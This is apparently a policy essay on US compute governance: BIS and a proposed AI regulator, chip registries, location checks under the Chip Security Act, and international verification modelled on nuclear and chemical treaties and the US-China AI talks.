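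Nuclear rules are a more useful precedent for setting thresholds, because they also deal with materials whose danger depends on quantity. Under the NRC's *§ 110.41 Executive Branch review*, an application to export more than 10 grams of plutonium goes to other departments. A compute rule could similarly exempt a few dozen chips and cover 100,000. But the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes slowly, whereas a chip threshold would need regular revision. Chips also have far more harmless uses than plutonium.

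Training runs resemble reactors much more than chips do. A regulator might see 30 large runs a year, each at a known site with an owner who has spent a great deal of money, so individual licences suit them. The resemblance breaks down when the run ends, because it produces a file of weights that anyone with access can copy. The nearest nuclear equivalent is know-how, and controlling it has been the least successful part of the nuclear system.

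### Dividing AI authority in the same way

The nuclear system works best where a published list assigns each item to one agency. For AI, BIS could keep authority over chip exports, and the new regulator could oversee domestic training runs and data centers. Weights would need a more careful rule because domestic training runs produce them, but they can be sent abroad within hours. The regulator could set the security conditions for storing weights, and BIS could decide whether a foreigner may receive them. Congress should also require the agencies to answer companies' questions about the boundary in writing and publish the answers without trade secrets, so that companies with the same question get the same rule.

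Some cases would still belong to both agencies. Suppose a Chinese-owned company wants to rent chips in Virginia for a run of 10^27 operations, and Congress has passed the Remote Access Security Act. The regulator would be concerned with the model and BIS with the customer. The company could file one application with the regulator, which would have to consult BIS before issuing a licence, much as the NRC has to hear from the State Department. If BIS objected, a named official could settle the dispute in writing within, say, two weeks. The president is the obvious choice for the largest cases, since he can probably dismiss the heads of both agencies.

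Each consultation needs a deadline with a consequence for missing it, which Energy's 30-day targets lacked. If BIS missed its deadline on an ordinary application, the regulator could treat its silence as agreement. In a case like the one in Virginia, the decision should go to the named official instead, because an understaffed agency might otherwise approve a dangerous project by default. The time limit should also cover the whole review, including the slowest agency's part.

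Both agencies would have to see the same application file. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies, GAO Says* (2025) reports that officials who review BIS's applications told GAO they had sometimes recommended denial only to start the formal dispute process, in which everyone gets more information. A shared application system would remove that reason to recommend denial, and the developer would not have to describe the same cluster twice.

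## Two chip registries and two sets of reports

A shared application file would save a developer from describing its cluster twice, but BIS and a new safety regulator would probably each still want a chip registry to track the chips afterwards. A chip registry is an official record of who holds which AI chips and where. As an export agency, BIS would organize its registry by sale, destination and end user, while the safety regulator would use cluster, operator and use. Companies would report many of the same chips twice, and the two registries would soon disagree.

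### Location checks for exported chips

The Chip Security Act contains the nearest thing to a federal chip registry. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Senate version, *S. 1705* (2025), in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced Rep. Bill Huizenga's version in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). *UNANIMOUS*, from Huizenga's office, gives the vote as 42–0.

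The act is now part of the annual defense bill. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, reported on December 8 that the House could vote that week. The Business Times (2026), in *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*, expected Congress to pass the bill within days. It also reported that in 2025 Nvidia, with White House backing, got a similar measure removed from that year's defense bill.

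In June, Huizenga drafted a version for the defense bill. That draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a way of checking that exported AI chips had not gone to China or another country of concern. The department could accept periodic audits, signed statements from a trusted American company that controls the chips, or electronic "pings".

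In a ping check, a server at a known location sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives after 4 milliseconds is at most 600 kilometers away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least about 17 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem closer without copying the key. The check gives only a rough location and doesn't show who is using the chip.

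In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Nvidia belongs to the association, but Rep. Bill Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They never put this in writing, and Nvidia hasn't confirmed it. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates the government's own costs at $12 million through 2031.

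Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" audits need not be random, so a holder could move chips before the auditors arrive. Rehman has no legal training, but the point is sound. Nuclear inspectors have long made short-notice visits for the same reason.

The June text would also let the commerce secretary keep a record of each chip's location and current end user. The secretary could demand information for that record only about chips being exported, and the text does not direct the secretary to apply any rule to chips in the United States. The Commerce Department could also decide whether companies must report failed checks. An earlier draft from the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) would have required export licence holders to report a chip that turned up in the wrong place, with the wrong user or with signs of tampering.

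### Reports on runs, sites and incidents

BIS once tried to collect the kind of information a safety regulator would want. *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (Bullock, 2024) describes the agency's September 2024 proposal. Every quarter, a company would have told BIS about any training run above 10^26 operations, or computing cluster above 10^20 operations a second, that it planned for the next six months. The company would then have had 30 days to answer questions from BIS and seven days to answer any follow-up questions. BIS would have had to ask about safety tests and the protection of model weights, and could have asked about other topics.

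Anthropic wanted reports twice a year instead of quarterly and more time to answer. OpenAI asked BIS to use the information only to ensure that safe and reliable AI remained available. According to Bullock, no leading lab opposed regular reporting in principle. He expected BIS to finish the rule in some form unless the next administration changed course. The next administration did change course, and no presidential order has supported the proposal since January 2025.

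Senator Bernie Sanders's data-center bill would collect yet another set of facts. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop the construction of AI data centers until Congress passed laws on AI safety, jobs and the environment. The Energy Department would publish quarterly reports on each site's electricity, water, finances and jobs, and could issue subpoenas and inspect sites to verify the information. The reports would not have to cover chips or training runs. Most of the sites covered would draw more than 20 megawatts, enough for somewhat under 16,000 H100s at the ratio used earlier. The Commerce Department would keep its export controls on the chips. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee in March 2026 and is not law.

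State laws mostly concern developers and their models. Since January 1, 2026, California's law on frontier models has required developers to report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The largest developers must also send the office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Starting January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require incident reports within 72 hours to a new office in the state's financial regulator. If Congress also passed the FRONTIER Act and left these duties in place, a developer might have to report the same escaped model to California, New York and the federal government.

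California's emergency office may accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of its own, so a developer could satisfy both governments with one report. Congress could copy this partial solution to duplicate reporting.

### One cluster over a year

Suppose BIS gets a fuller chip registry than the Chip Security Act would give it. *Policy Actions For Reliable And Robust AI Compute Governance*, a short policy memo, proposes such a registry, in which manufacturers register each chip and companies report each transfer. Suppose also that the safety regulator receives quarterly reports on every large cluster, like those the 2024 Senate framework held by AGORA envisaged for large purchases and rentals. An American cloud company then fills a data center in Texas with 100,000 H100s.

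| Month | What happens | BIS's registry | The regulator's registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | The company buys the chips and trains its own model | 100,000 chips, owned by the company | One cluster of 100,000, operated by the company |
| March | It leases 40,000 to a developer for the rest of the year | No change, because no chip has a new owner | 60,000 operated by the company, 40,000 by the developer |
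| July | It replaces 30,000 of its own H100s with 20,000 B200s | 120,000 chips, owned by the company | 50,000 operated by the company, 40,000 by the developer |
| October | It sells 28,000 of the old chips to a buyer in Malaysia and says it scrapped the other 2,000 | 92,000 owned by the company, 28,000 by the buyer | No change |

By the end of the year, BIS lists 92,000 chips in Texas and the regulator lists 90,000, even though nobody has filed a false report with either agency. The company reported its purchases and its sale to BIS, but scrapping a chip isn't a transfer, so the 2,000 scrapped chips stay on BIS's list. It told the regulator what was installed in the data center.

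The July upgrade also makes the cluster about 15 percent faster, which a chip count would not show. The number of chips falls by 10 percent, but each B200 does more than twice the work of an H100.

### What someone could hide

If the 2,000 H100s went to a smuggler instead of a scrapyard, they could complete a run of 10^25 operations in about 145 days at the 40 percent utilization assumed earlier. Neither agency would notice the diversion from its own list, because BIS would assume the chips were still in Texas and the regulator would have stopped counting them when they left the cluster. Comparing the lists would at least give an investigator a reason to ask for proof of disposal. Under the June text of the Chip Security Act, however, BIS might have no entry for the Texas chips, only for the 28,000 in Malaysia, so there would be nothing to compare.

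A smuggler could also use the same chips to satisfy two inspectors. Suppose BIS auditors counted 5,000 chips in a warehouse in March and the regulator's inspectors counted 5,000 in a data center in April. The owner might have moved one batch from the warehouse to the data center, and neither agency would notice if another 5,000 chips were missing.

A developer that wanted to hide a training run could buy 30,000 H100s in small lots through several companies, install them together and never report the cluster. The chips could finish a run of 10^26 operations in a little over three months. BIS would know about the purchases but have little reason to investigate domestic sales, while the regulator would have a strong reason to investigate but wouldn't know about them.

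Renting could be quicker, since the 40,000 leased chips would need about 72 days for the same run. A quarter lasts about 91 days, so if the regulator collected only a snapshot on the last day of each quarter, a lease that short could begin and end between two reports. BIS would have no record of the lease because no chip changed owners.

### Identifiers and a shared portal

The simplest remedy is to give every chip one number that both agencies use. Export filings today usually give only a quantity and a buyer, which isn't enough to tell whether two batches are the same. A printed serial number would help, though a smuggler could copy it. Nvidia's H100 contains a unique cryptographic key that can be used to verify the chip's identity remotely. If both agencies used the same numbers, a computer could identify the 2,000 missing chips in minutes.

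Companies could then file everything through one portal, which would send each agency the parts it needed. BIS's own systems show how such sharing can go wrong. GAO found that BIS processes licence applications in an unclassified system, while the other departments review them in a classified one run by the Defense Department. BIS keeps its background reports on foreign buyers on a third system, a classified website that few reviewers can open. Energy Department officials told GAO that they don't always know such a report exists.

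Financial regulators have tried a joint form. After the 2008 crisis, Congress told the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees derivatives, to agree on what hedge funds and similar private funds should report. In 2011 they adopted Form PF, which firms file through one electronic system. At first the CFTC accepted Form PF in place of much of its own form.

The arrangement gave regulators regular data on hedge funds' borrowing that they had lacked before the crisis, but the single filing didn't last. In 2020 the CFTC shortened its own form and stopped accepting Form PF as a substitute, so firms regulated by both agencies went back to filing two forms. On the new form, the CFTC asked for each fund's standard identification number, partly so that its staff could match the answers with other data. Agencies sharing an AI portal might also gradually go back to asking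 their own questions, but common chip numbers would still be useful for matching their data.

### Who keeps the record, and in whose terms

One agency should be responsible for the shared record, because otherwise each can leave problems for the other to fix. BIS officials, for example, told GAO that adding information-sharing functions to the Defense Department's system would be Defense's responsibility. The White House budget office can already name one agency to collect information for several agencies under section 3509 of title 44 of the US Code.

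BIS seems better placed than the regulator to keep the chip registry. It already deals with the manufacturers, each record would start with a sale, and most smuggling cases would go to its investigators. But BIS has often made it hard for its partners to see what it knows, so the regulator should be able to search the registry without sending BIS a request each time. The regulator should also control the entries on who operates the chips and how they are used, which its staff would understand better.

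The agencies would also have to agree on definitions. "End user" is ambiguous for a data center, because the owner receives the chips but its customers run the programs. Whether a group of chips counts as a "cluster" could depend on the numerical precision at which its performance is measured. At 16-bit precision, the Texas company's original 100,000 H100s have a combined peak of about 9.9 × 10^19 operations a second, just under the threshold BIS proposed in 2024. At 8-bit precision, their peak is almost 2 × 10^20, well over it. If BIS used one measure and the regulator the other, only one of them would know about the cluster. Reports should also give each customer's chip-hours for the whole quarter, so that they include short leases that begin and end between snapshots.

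Shared definitions are slow to change because both agencies have to agree. The SEC and CFTC adopted a major revision of Form PF in February 2024, then postponed the compliance date at least three times, the third time to October 2026. A compute regulator could not wait that long to fix a definition that developers had learned to get around. Congress could let the regulator change the definitions used for clusters after consulting BIS for a fixed period, even if BIS still objected.

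### When the law keeps the data apart

Section 1761(h) of ECRA bars the public release of licence applications, BIS's decisions on them and evidence from its investigations, unless the commerce secretary decides that release is in the national interest. It also requires officials to share information with other agencies that enforce export controls. A domestic safety regulator wouldn't ordinarily be one of those agencies, so BIS could probably share its records with the regulator but would not have to. A cautious government lawyer might well advise against sharing them. The June text of the Chip Security Act would apply the same section to the new chip record.

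Even if BIS shared its records, the regulator might not be able to use them fully. For example, if it refused a training licence because the records suggested that the applicant had sold chips to a smuggler, it might be unable to publish that reason or explain it to state officials. The Defense Production Act, the basis for the 2024 proposal, has its own secrecy rule, with up to a year in prison for willful violations. If BIS revived the reports proposed in 2024, it would hold records on the same cluster under two different secrecy rules.

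The law behind Form PF handles this better. The SEC must keep the reports confidential, but it can share them with any federal agency that requests them for a purpose within that agency's jurisdiction, and the recipient must protect them just as carefully. Congress could adopt similar wording for chips and require BIS to answer requests within a few days. Congress should also say when the regulator may use the data in a licence decision, and what the applicant may see.

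Companies can fairly object to unlimited exchange because a cluster report could reveal a developer's plans months before release. They will also write more guarded safety reports if they expect export investigators to see them. The agencies could address part of this concern by comparing the chip numbers automatically and opening the full files only when the lists don't match.

### What two records are good for

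Some duplication is worthwhile because one registry can include chips that the other misses. If the country has a million AI chips and each agency's list independently misses 5 percent of them, only about 2,500 chips are missing from both. But if both lists come from a single form filled in by the owner, they miss the same 50,000.

Two independent lists also make it possible to estimate how many chips are missing from both. Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way. If each agency lists 950,000 chips and 902,500 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 950,000 × 950,000 ÷ 902,500, or one million. The lists together contain 997,500 different chips, so an estimated 2,500 are on neither. The estimate would be too low if smugglers or others hid chips from both agencies, but it would still reveal ordinary gaps in reporting.

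Keeping two registries would also produce many false alarms. In the same example, 95,000 chips appear on only one list, mostly because of clerical mistakes. If 20 people handled the reports, as in the earlier staffing estimate, each would have 4,750 mismatches to resolve. Nobody would notice a smuggler's 2,000 chips among them. The registries would have to use shared numbers and definitions to remove most of the clerical errors before a second record could help much in catching crime.

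The independence comes from different people reporting the same chips, so Congress could keep it with one database. Manufacturers and resellers would report sales, data-center operators would report clusters, and both agencies could search the combined record. Electricity figures like those Sanders's bill would collect could provide another check, especially if they came from the utility. A site that reports 50,000 H100s but draws 135 megawatts probably has about twice that many, or some other heavy load that its operator should be able to explain.

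## National regulators as counterparts in international verification

A shared chip record would also matter internationally, because any agreement to limit AI training would have to start from a count of each country's chips. Treaties bind governments, and an international inspector can't fine a company or get a warrant to enter its data center. Each country therefore needs an office that declares its chips and data centers, hosts the inspectors, protects companies' trade secrets and answers for any violation. Nuclear and chemical treaties have relied on such offices for decades, including BIS in the United States.

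### Accounting for nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons don't turn civilian uranium or plutonium into bombs. It leaves the bookkeeping to the countries themselves:

1. The country sets up a national accounting system and divides its nuclear plants into areas where operators can measure whatever enters and leaves.
2. Operators report each change to a national office, which sends the figures to the IAEA within 30 days of the end of the month.
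3. Usually once a year, each plant measures everything it holds, and the office reports how far the result differs from the books.
4. IAEA inspectors take their own measurements, check seals and cameras, and compare the plant's records with the office's reports.
5. If the country can't explain a serious discrepancy, the IAEA's board can report it to the UN Security Council.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships 15, so its books show 105. If the plant measures 104.5, half a kilogram is unaccounted for. Measurement error causes gaps like this, and inspectors compare them with 8 kilograms, the IAEA's estimate of what a country might need for one bomb.

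A similar balance for compute would be much less precise. At the 40 percent utilization assumed earlier, 100,000 H100s perform about 3.1 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. If the operator's logs account for 95 percent of that, about 1.6 × 10^25 operations are missing, which is more than the European threshold. A hidden run that used the missing amount every quarter would pass 10^26 in about 19 months. But an honest site whose chips ran at 38 percent would show the same gap, so the national office would have to check what the chips had been computing.

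The nuclear system is also weakest for the United States and China, the countries that matter most for an agreement on AI training. They are among the five nuclear powers recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, all of which accept IAEA inspections only voluntarily and only at civilian sites. An AI agreement would achieve little if inspections in these two countries were similarly voluntary and limited.

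### Hosting chemical inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) is a closer precedent because it applies the same rules to every member, including China. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, sends inspectors to government and industrial sites. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook* describes how inspections work at American companies.

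The amount of a chemical that makes a plant subject to inspection depends on how dangerous the chemical is. The threshold is 100 grams a year for the chemicals most closely tied to weapons and 200 metric tons for those with large commercial uses. The company sends a declaration to BIS, which passes it to the OPCW. When the OPCW selects the plant for inspection, it notifies the State Department, the "national authority" under the treaty, which notifies the company. BIS asks the company for consent and offers to send staff ahead to help it prepare. If the company refuses, BIS seeks a warrant.

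The inspectors arrive with a copy of the declaration. After a briefing of up to three hours, they tour the site, examine equipment and compare the declaration with production records. At a plant that makes one of the common chemicals, they have 24 hours unless BIS extends the visit. They then give BIS their draft findings, which BIS checks with the company before both team leaders sign them. The OPCW sends a final report about two weeks after the inspectors return.

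BIS protects only the information that the company identifies as secret. Staff may cover equipment, log off computers and plan a route around sensitive areas. The leader of the BIS team decides whether a request for access is reasonable. These methods would be harder to use in a data center. An inspector can confirm which chemical a plant makes without learning every step of the process, but the record of what an AI developer's chips have computed may itself be the trade secret.

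For the riskiest plants, the United States and the OPCW negotiate a site-specific agreement. The Code of Federal Regulations (2015) lets BIS take part in the negotiations and gives it a say over the final text, and it lets the company comment. Similar agreements would suit the few dozen largest data centers, where the parties could settle in advance which logs inspectors may read and on whose computers.

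When another country suspects a violation of the Chemical Weapons Convention in the United States, it can ask for an explanation, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) collects the facts from the company. The other country can also request a "challenge inspection", even of a site that never had to file a declaration, and BIS would host and escort the inspectors. No country is known to have requested one since the treaty took effect in 1997. American law also lets the president refuse an inspection that he decides may threaten national security, so BIS can admit inspectors only if the government permits it.

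### What BIS has already done

The United States completed its first industry inspection under the treaty in May 2000. By February 2006, the Bureau of Industry and Security had hosted 67 inspections, about 12 a year, and submitted some 7,400 declarations and amendments. The number of inspections had reached 100 by 2009.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the industry program for the US Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the International Atomic Energy Agency more information and access than ordinary nuclear accounting does. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Energy Department handle most nuclear sites, while BIS handles companies outside their authority, such as makers of certain enrichment equipment. This experience is useful for compute oversight because the program covers declarations of machinery and research as well as nuclear material.

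This record weakens the claim that only a new regulator could represent the United States in AI verification. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, its Treaty Compliance Division receives both the chemical declarations and the certificates that exporters file after shipping certain chemicals to countries outside the treaty.

But BIS mostly escorts international inspectors, whose own chemists do the checks. It had to host only about a dozen visits a year in the early period, while the staffing estimate above assumed 200 domestic data-center visits. Its authority also comes from a law that Congress passed to carry out the chemical treaty. An AI agreement would need its own law, and Congress could name any agency in it. BIS's experience would give it an advantage in procedure but almost none in judging AI models.

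### Plans for an international agency

Belfield proposes the most complete plan for linking domestic licensing to an international body. Each country would first adopt the domestic rules described earlier. An International AI Agency would then set common standards and check that countries followed them. A Secure Chips Agreement would give countries an incentive to comply, because only those whose rules the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips.

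The agency would begin with easy checks, such as whether companies had published the safety policies they promised. It would later try remote monitoring of chips, and finally audits of data centers. The chip agreement would also grow in stages, from identification numbers and a registry to random audits and hardware security features. Like the IAEA, the agency would help its members use AI as well as police them, which would give countries without a frontier developer a reason to join.

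Belfield points out that training AI requires enormous physical sites, in answer to the objection that AI is software and can't be inspected like uranium. This is a good answer for the largest training runs, but he concedes that his plans would be much less compelling if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, made those sites unnecessary. His chip agreement also depends on a few firms controlling supply. He notes that many steps in making AI chips have one to three manufacturers, while goods on the nuclear suppliers' control list have between 6 and 59 each. China would lose less by staying outside the agreement as it makes more of its own chips.

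Belfield contrasts his proposed agency with a 2023 proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues for a body that would certify whole jurisdictions, as international aviation bodies do. Belfield's inspectors would visit data centers, while the certifying body would mainly examine whether the national regulator was doing its job. A country's standing would therefore depend on the quality of its regulator. In aviation, for example, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) found in 2021 that Mexico's regulator fell short of international standards, and Mexican airlines couldn't add flights to the United States until the FAA restored the country's rating in 2023.

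In the 2025 paper *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart argue that many of the ideal technical methods for verifying compliance aren't ready, but that physical inspection of data centers can often take their place. They add that the same approaches could serve domestic regulation. If they are right, a country could train its inspectors on its own companies before any treaty existed. It would also need many inspectors at first, because people would be doing work that hardware might do later.

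*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers of checks, so that one can make up for the weaknesses of another. It covers how to detect hidden backdoors in large numbers of chips, how to count compute when machines repeat the same operations, and how to protect whistleblowers from their own governments. A national regulator would be poorly suited to protecting whistleblowers, because it might be the body they needed protection from. An engineer who knew of a secret government project would need a way to reach the international agency directly.

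Congress has barely considered what role a national regulator would play in international verification. The bill from Sanders and Casar would make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, but their summary of the bill gives the new department no role in negotiating those agreements or hosting inspectors.

### Possible counterparts abroad

The EU AI Office has the strongest legal position, since it can already demand information from developers and fine them. It receives notices about models but has no register of chips. The EU could still act as a single counterpart for its 27 members. Its Euratom inspectors track civilian nuclear material across the bloc, and the IAEA works with them rather than only with each country separately.

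Britain's AI Security Institute has the staff to test models but no power to make a company declare a data center. A 2024 agreement with its American counterpart provided for joint tests and staff exchanges. That November, similar bodies from about ten countries and the EU formed an international network that left out China. Its members could agree on test methods and perhaps run tests together, but other offices would have to supply the figures on chips.

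China has no obvious counterpart, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a July 2026 guide to both governments. Its authority is spread across several bodies:

- The Cyberspace Administration registers generative AI services and requires security assessments of the models behind them.
- The National Development and Reform Commission plans AI data centers, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology has influence over computing infrastructure and hardware standards. Either might be able to supply a list of sites.
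- The Ministry of Commerce administers export controls, and the Foreign Ministry speaks for China in international talks.
- The China AI Safety and Development Association brings together research institutions, several of which test models. It is a network with no regulatory power.

Asia Society finds much the same gap between expertise and authority in Washington, where CAISI understands the models but can't control them. A new American regulator with both expertise and authority would still have to deal with several Chinese ministries. It might encourage Beijing to name a lead agency, but that decision would depend mostly on Chinese politics.

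### The talks with China

The US and Chinese presidents agreed in May 2026 to start a dialogue on AI. The first round took place in September as part of regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Chen's *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (2026) had named the US Treasury secretary as leader of the talks. Later in September, the two governments agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold another exchange by November, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

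Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that he also expected the United States and China to compare ways of testing models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had announced who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, although even a simple warning requires a responsible office in each country.

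The presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said afterwards they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a broader agreement on AI safety but gives no terms. Nothing the governments have published limits a training run or lets either side inspect the other's data centers. Another meeting is due in Miami in mid-December.

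Earlier talks between the US and China had trouble matching officials with counterparts. In Geneva in May 2024, the White House and the State Department led the American side, while China sent mainly political and foreign-policy officials. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) describes the Americans as technical experts facing diplomats. Asia Society thinks both delegations lacked people who could evaluate frontier models. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* adds that several Chinese technology and planning agencies played a supporting role. The accounts differ on the delegations' expertise but agree that the two governments had no natural pair of agencies to continue the work.

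### Trust and leverage

MacCarthy and Schonander want the new dialogue to exclude export controls and be limited to sharing methods for now. However, an analysis from Fudan University predicts that the talks will lean towards export controls because trade negotiators now coordinate the dialogue. BIS announced its remote-access rule only days before the Shenzhen meeting, which supports this prediction.

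China has a practical reason to distrust BIS as a partner. If an agreement required each country to declare every advanced chip, a complete Chinese list would include any smuggled Nvidia chips, and BIS's investigators could use it as evidence. China would probably leave those chips out, so the count would be wrong. BIS also has the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a member of China's AI safety association, on its Entity List, which Asia Society thinks would make the academy's participation awkward.

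A separate safety regulator could promise more credibly than BIS to keep the declarations from export investigators, but only if Congress wrote that promise into law. The law might also need an amnesty for smuggled chips already in China, which Congress would be reluctant to grant while it is tightening chip controls. The Chemical Weapons Convention suggests that distrust of BIS needn't prevent it from serving as the American counterpart. The treaty's members accept BIS as the host for inspections in the United States even though it also controls chemical exports, probably because the OPCW does the checking.

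Rival countries can also check each other without using exports as leverage. In 1991 Brazil and Argentina, which had both run secretive nuclear programs, created a joint agency that sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine plants and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones. This followed years of preparatory exchanges, in which each president visited the other country's enrichment plants. The United States and China, by contrast, have only begun to discuss how they test AI models.

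A safety regulator with no say over exports could do little to reward or penalize the behavior of countries that want American chips. This matters less for China than it once did. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced American AI chip that Chinese companies can buy with a licence, and Bessent says they have ordered few, though he also thinks China's own chips are many years behind. The regulator's lack of leverage matters more for countries that want large data centers but have no chip industry.

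Congress could have the regulator declare domestic chips and host inspectors, and leave negotiations to the State Department and export decisions to BIS. If the international agreement offered access to chips, the law should require BIS to approve ordinary exports to any country the international agency had certified, unless the president objected in writing. Otherwise BIS could block exports that American negotiators had offered.
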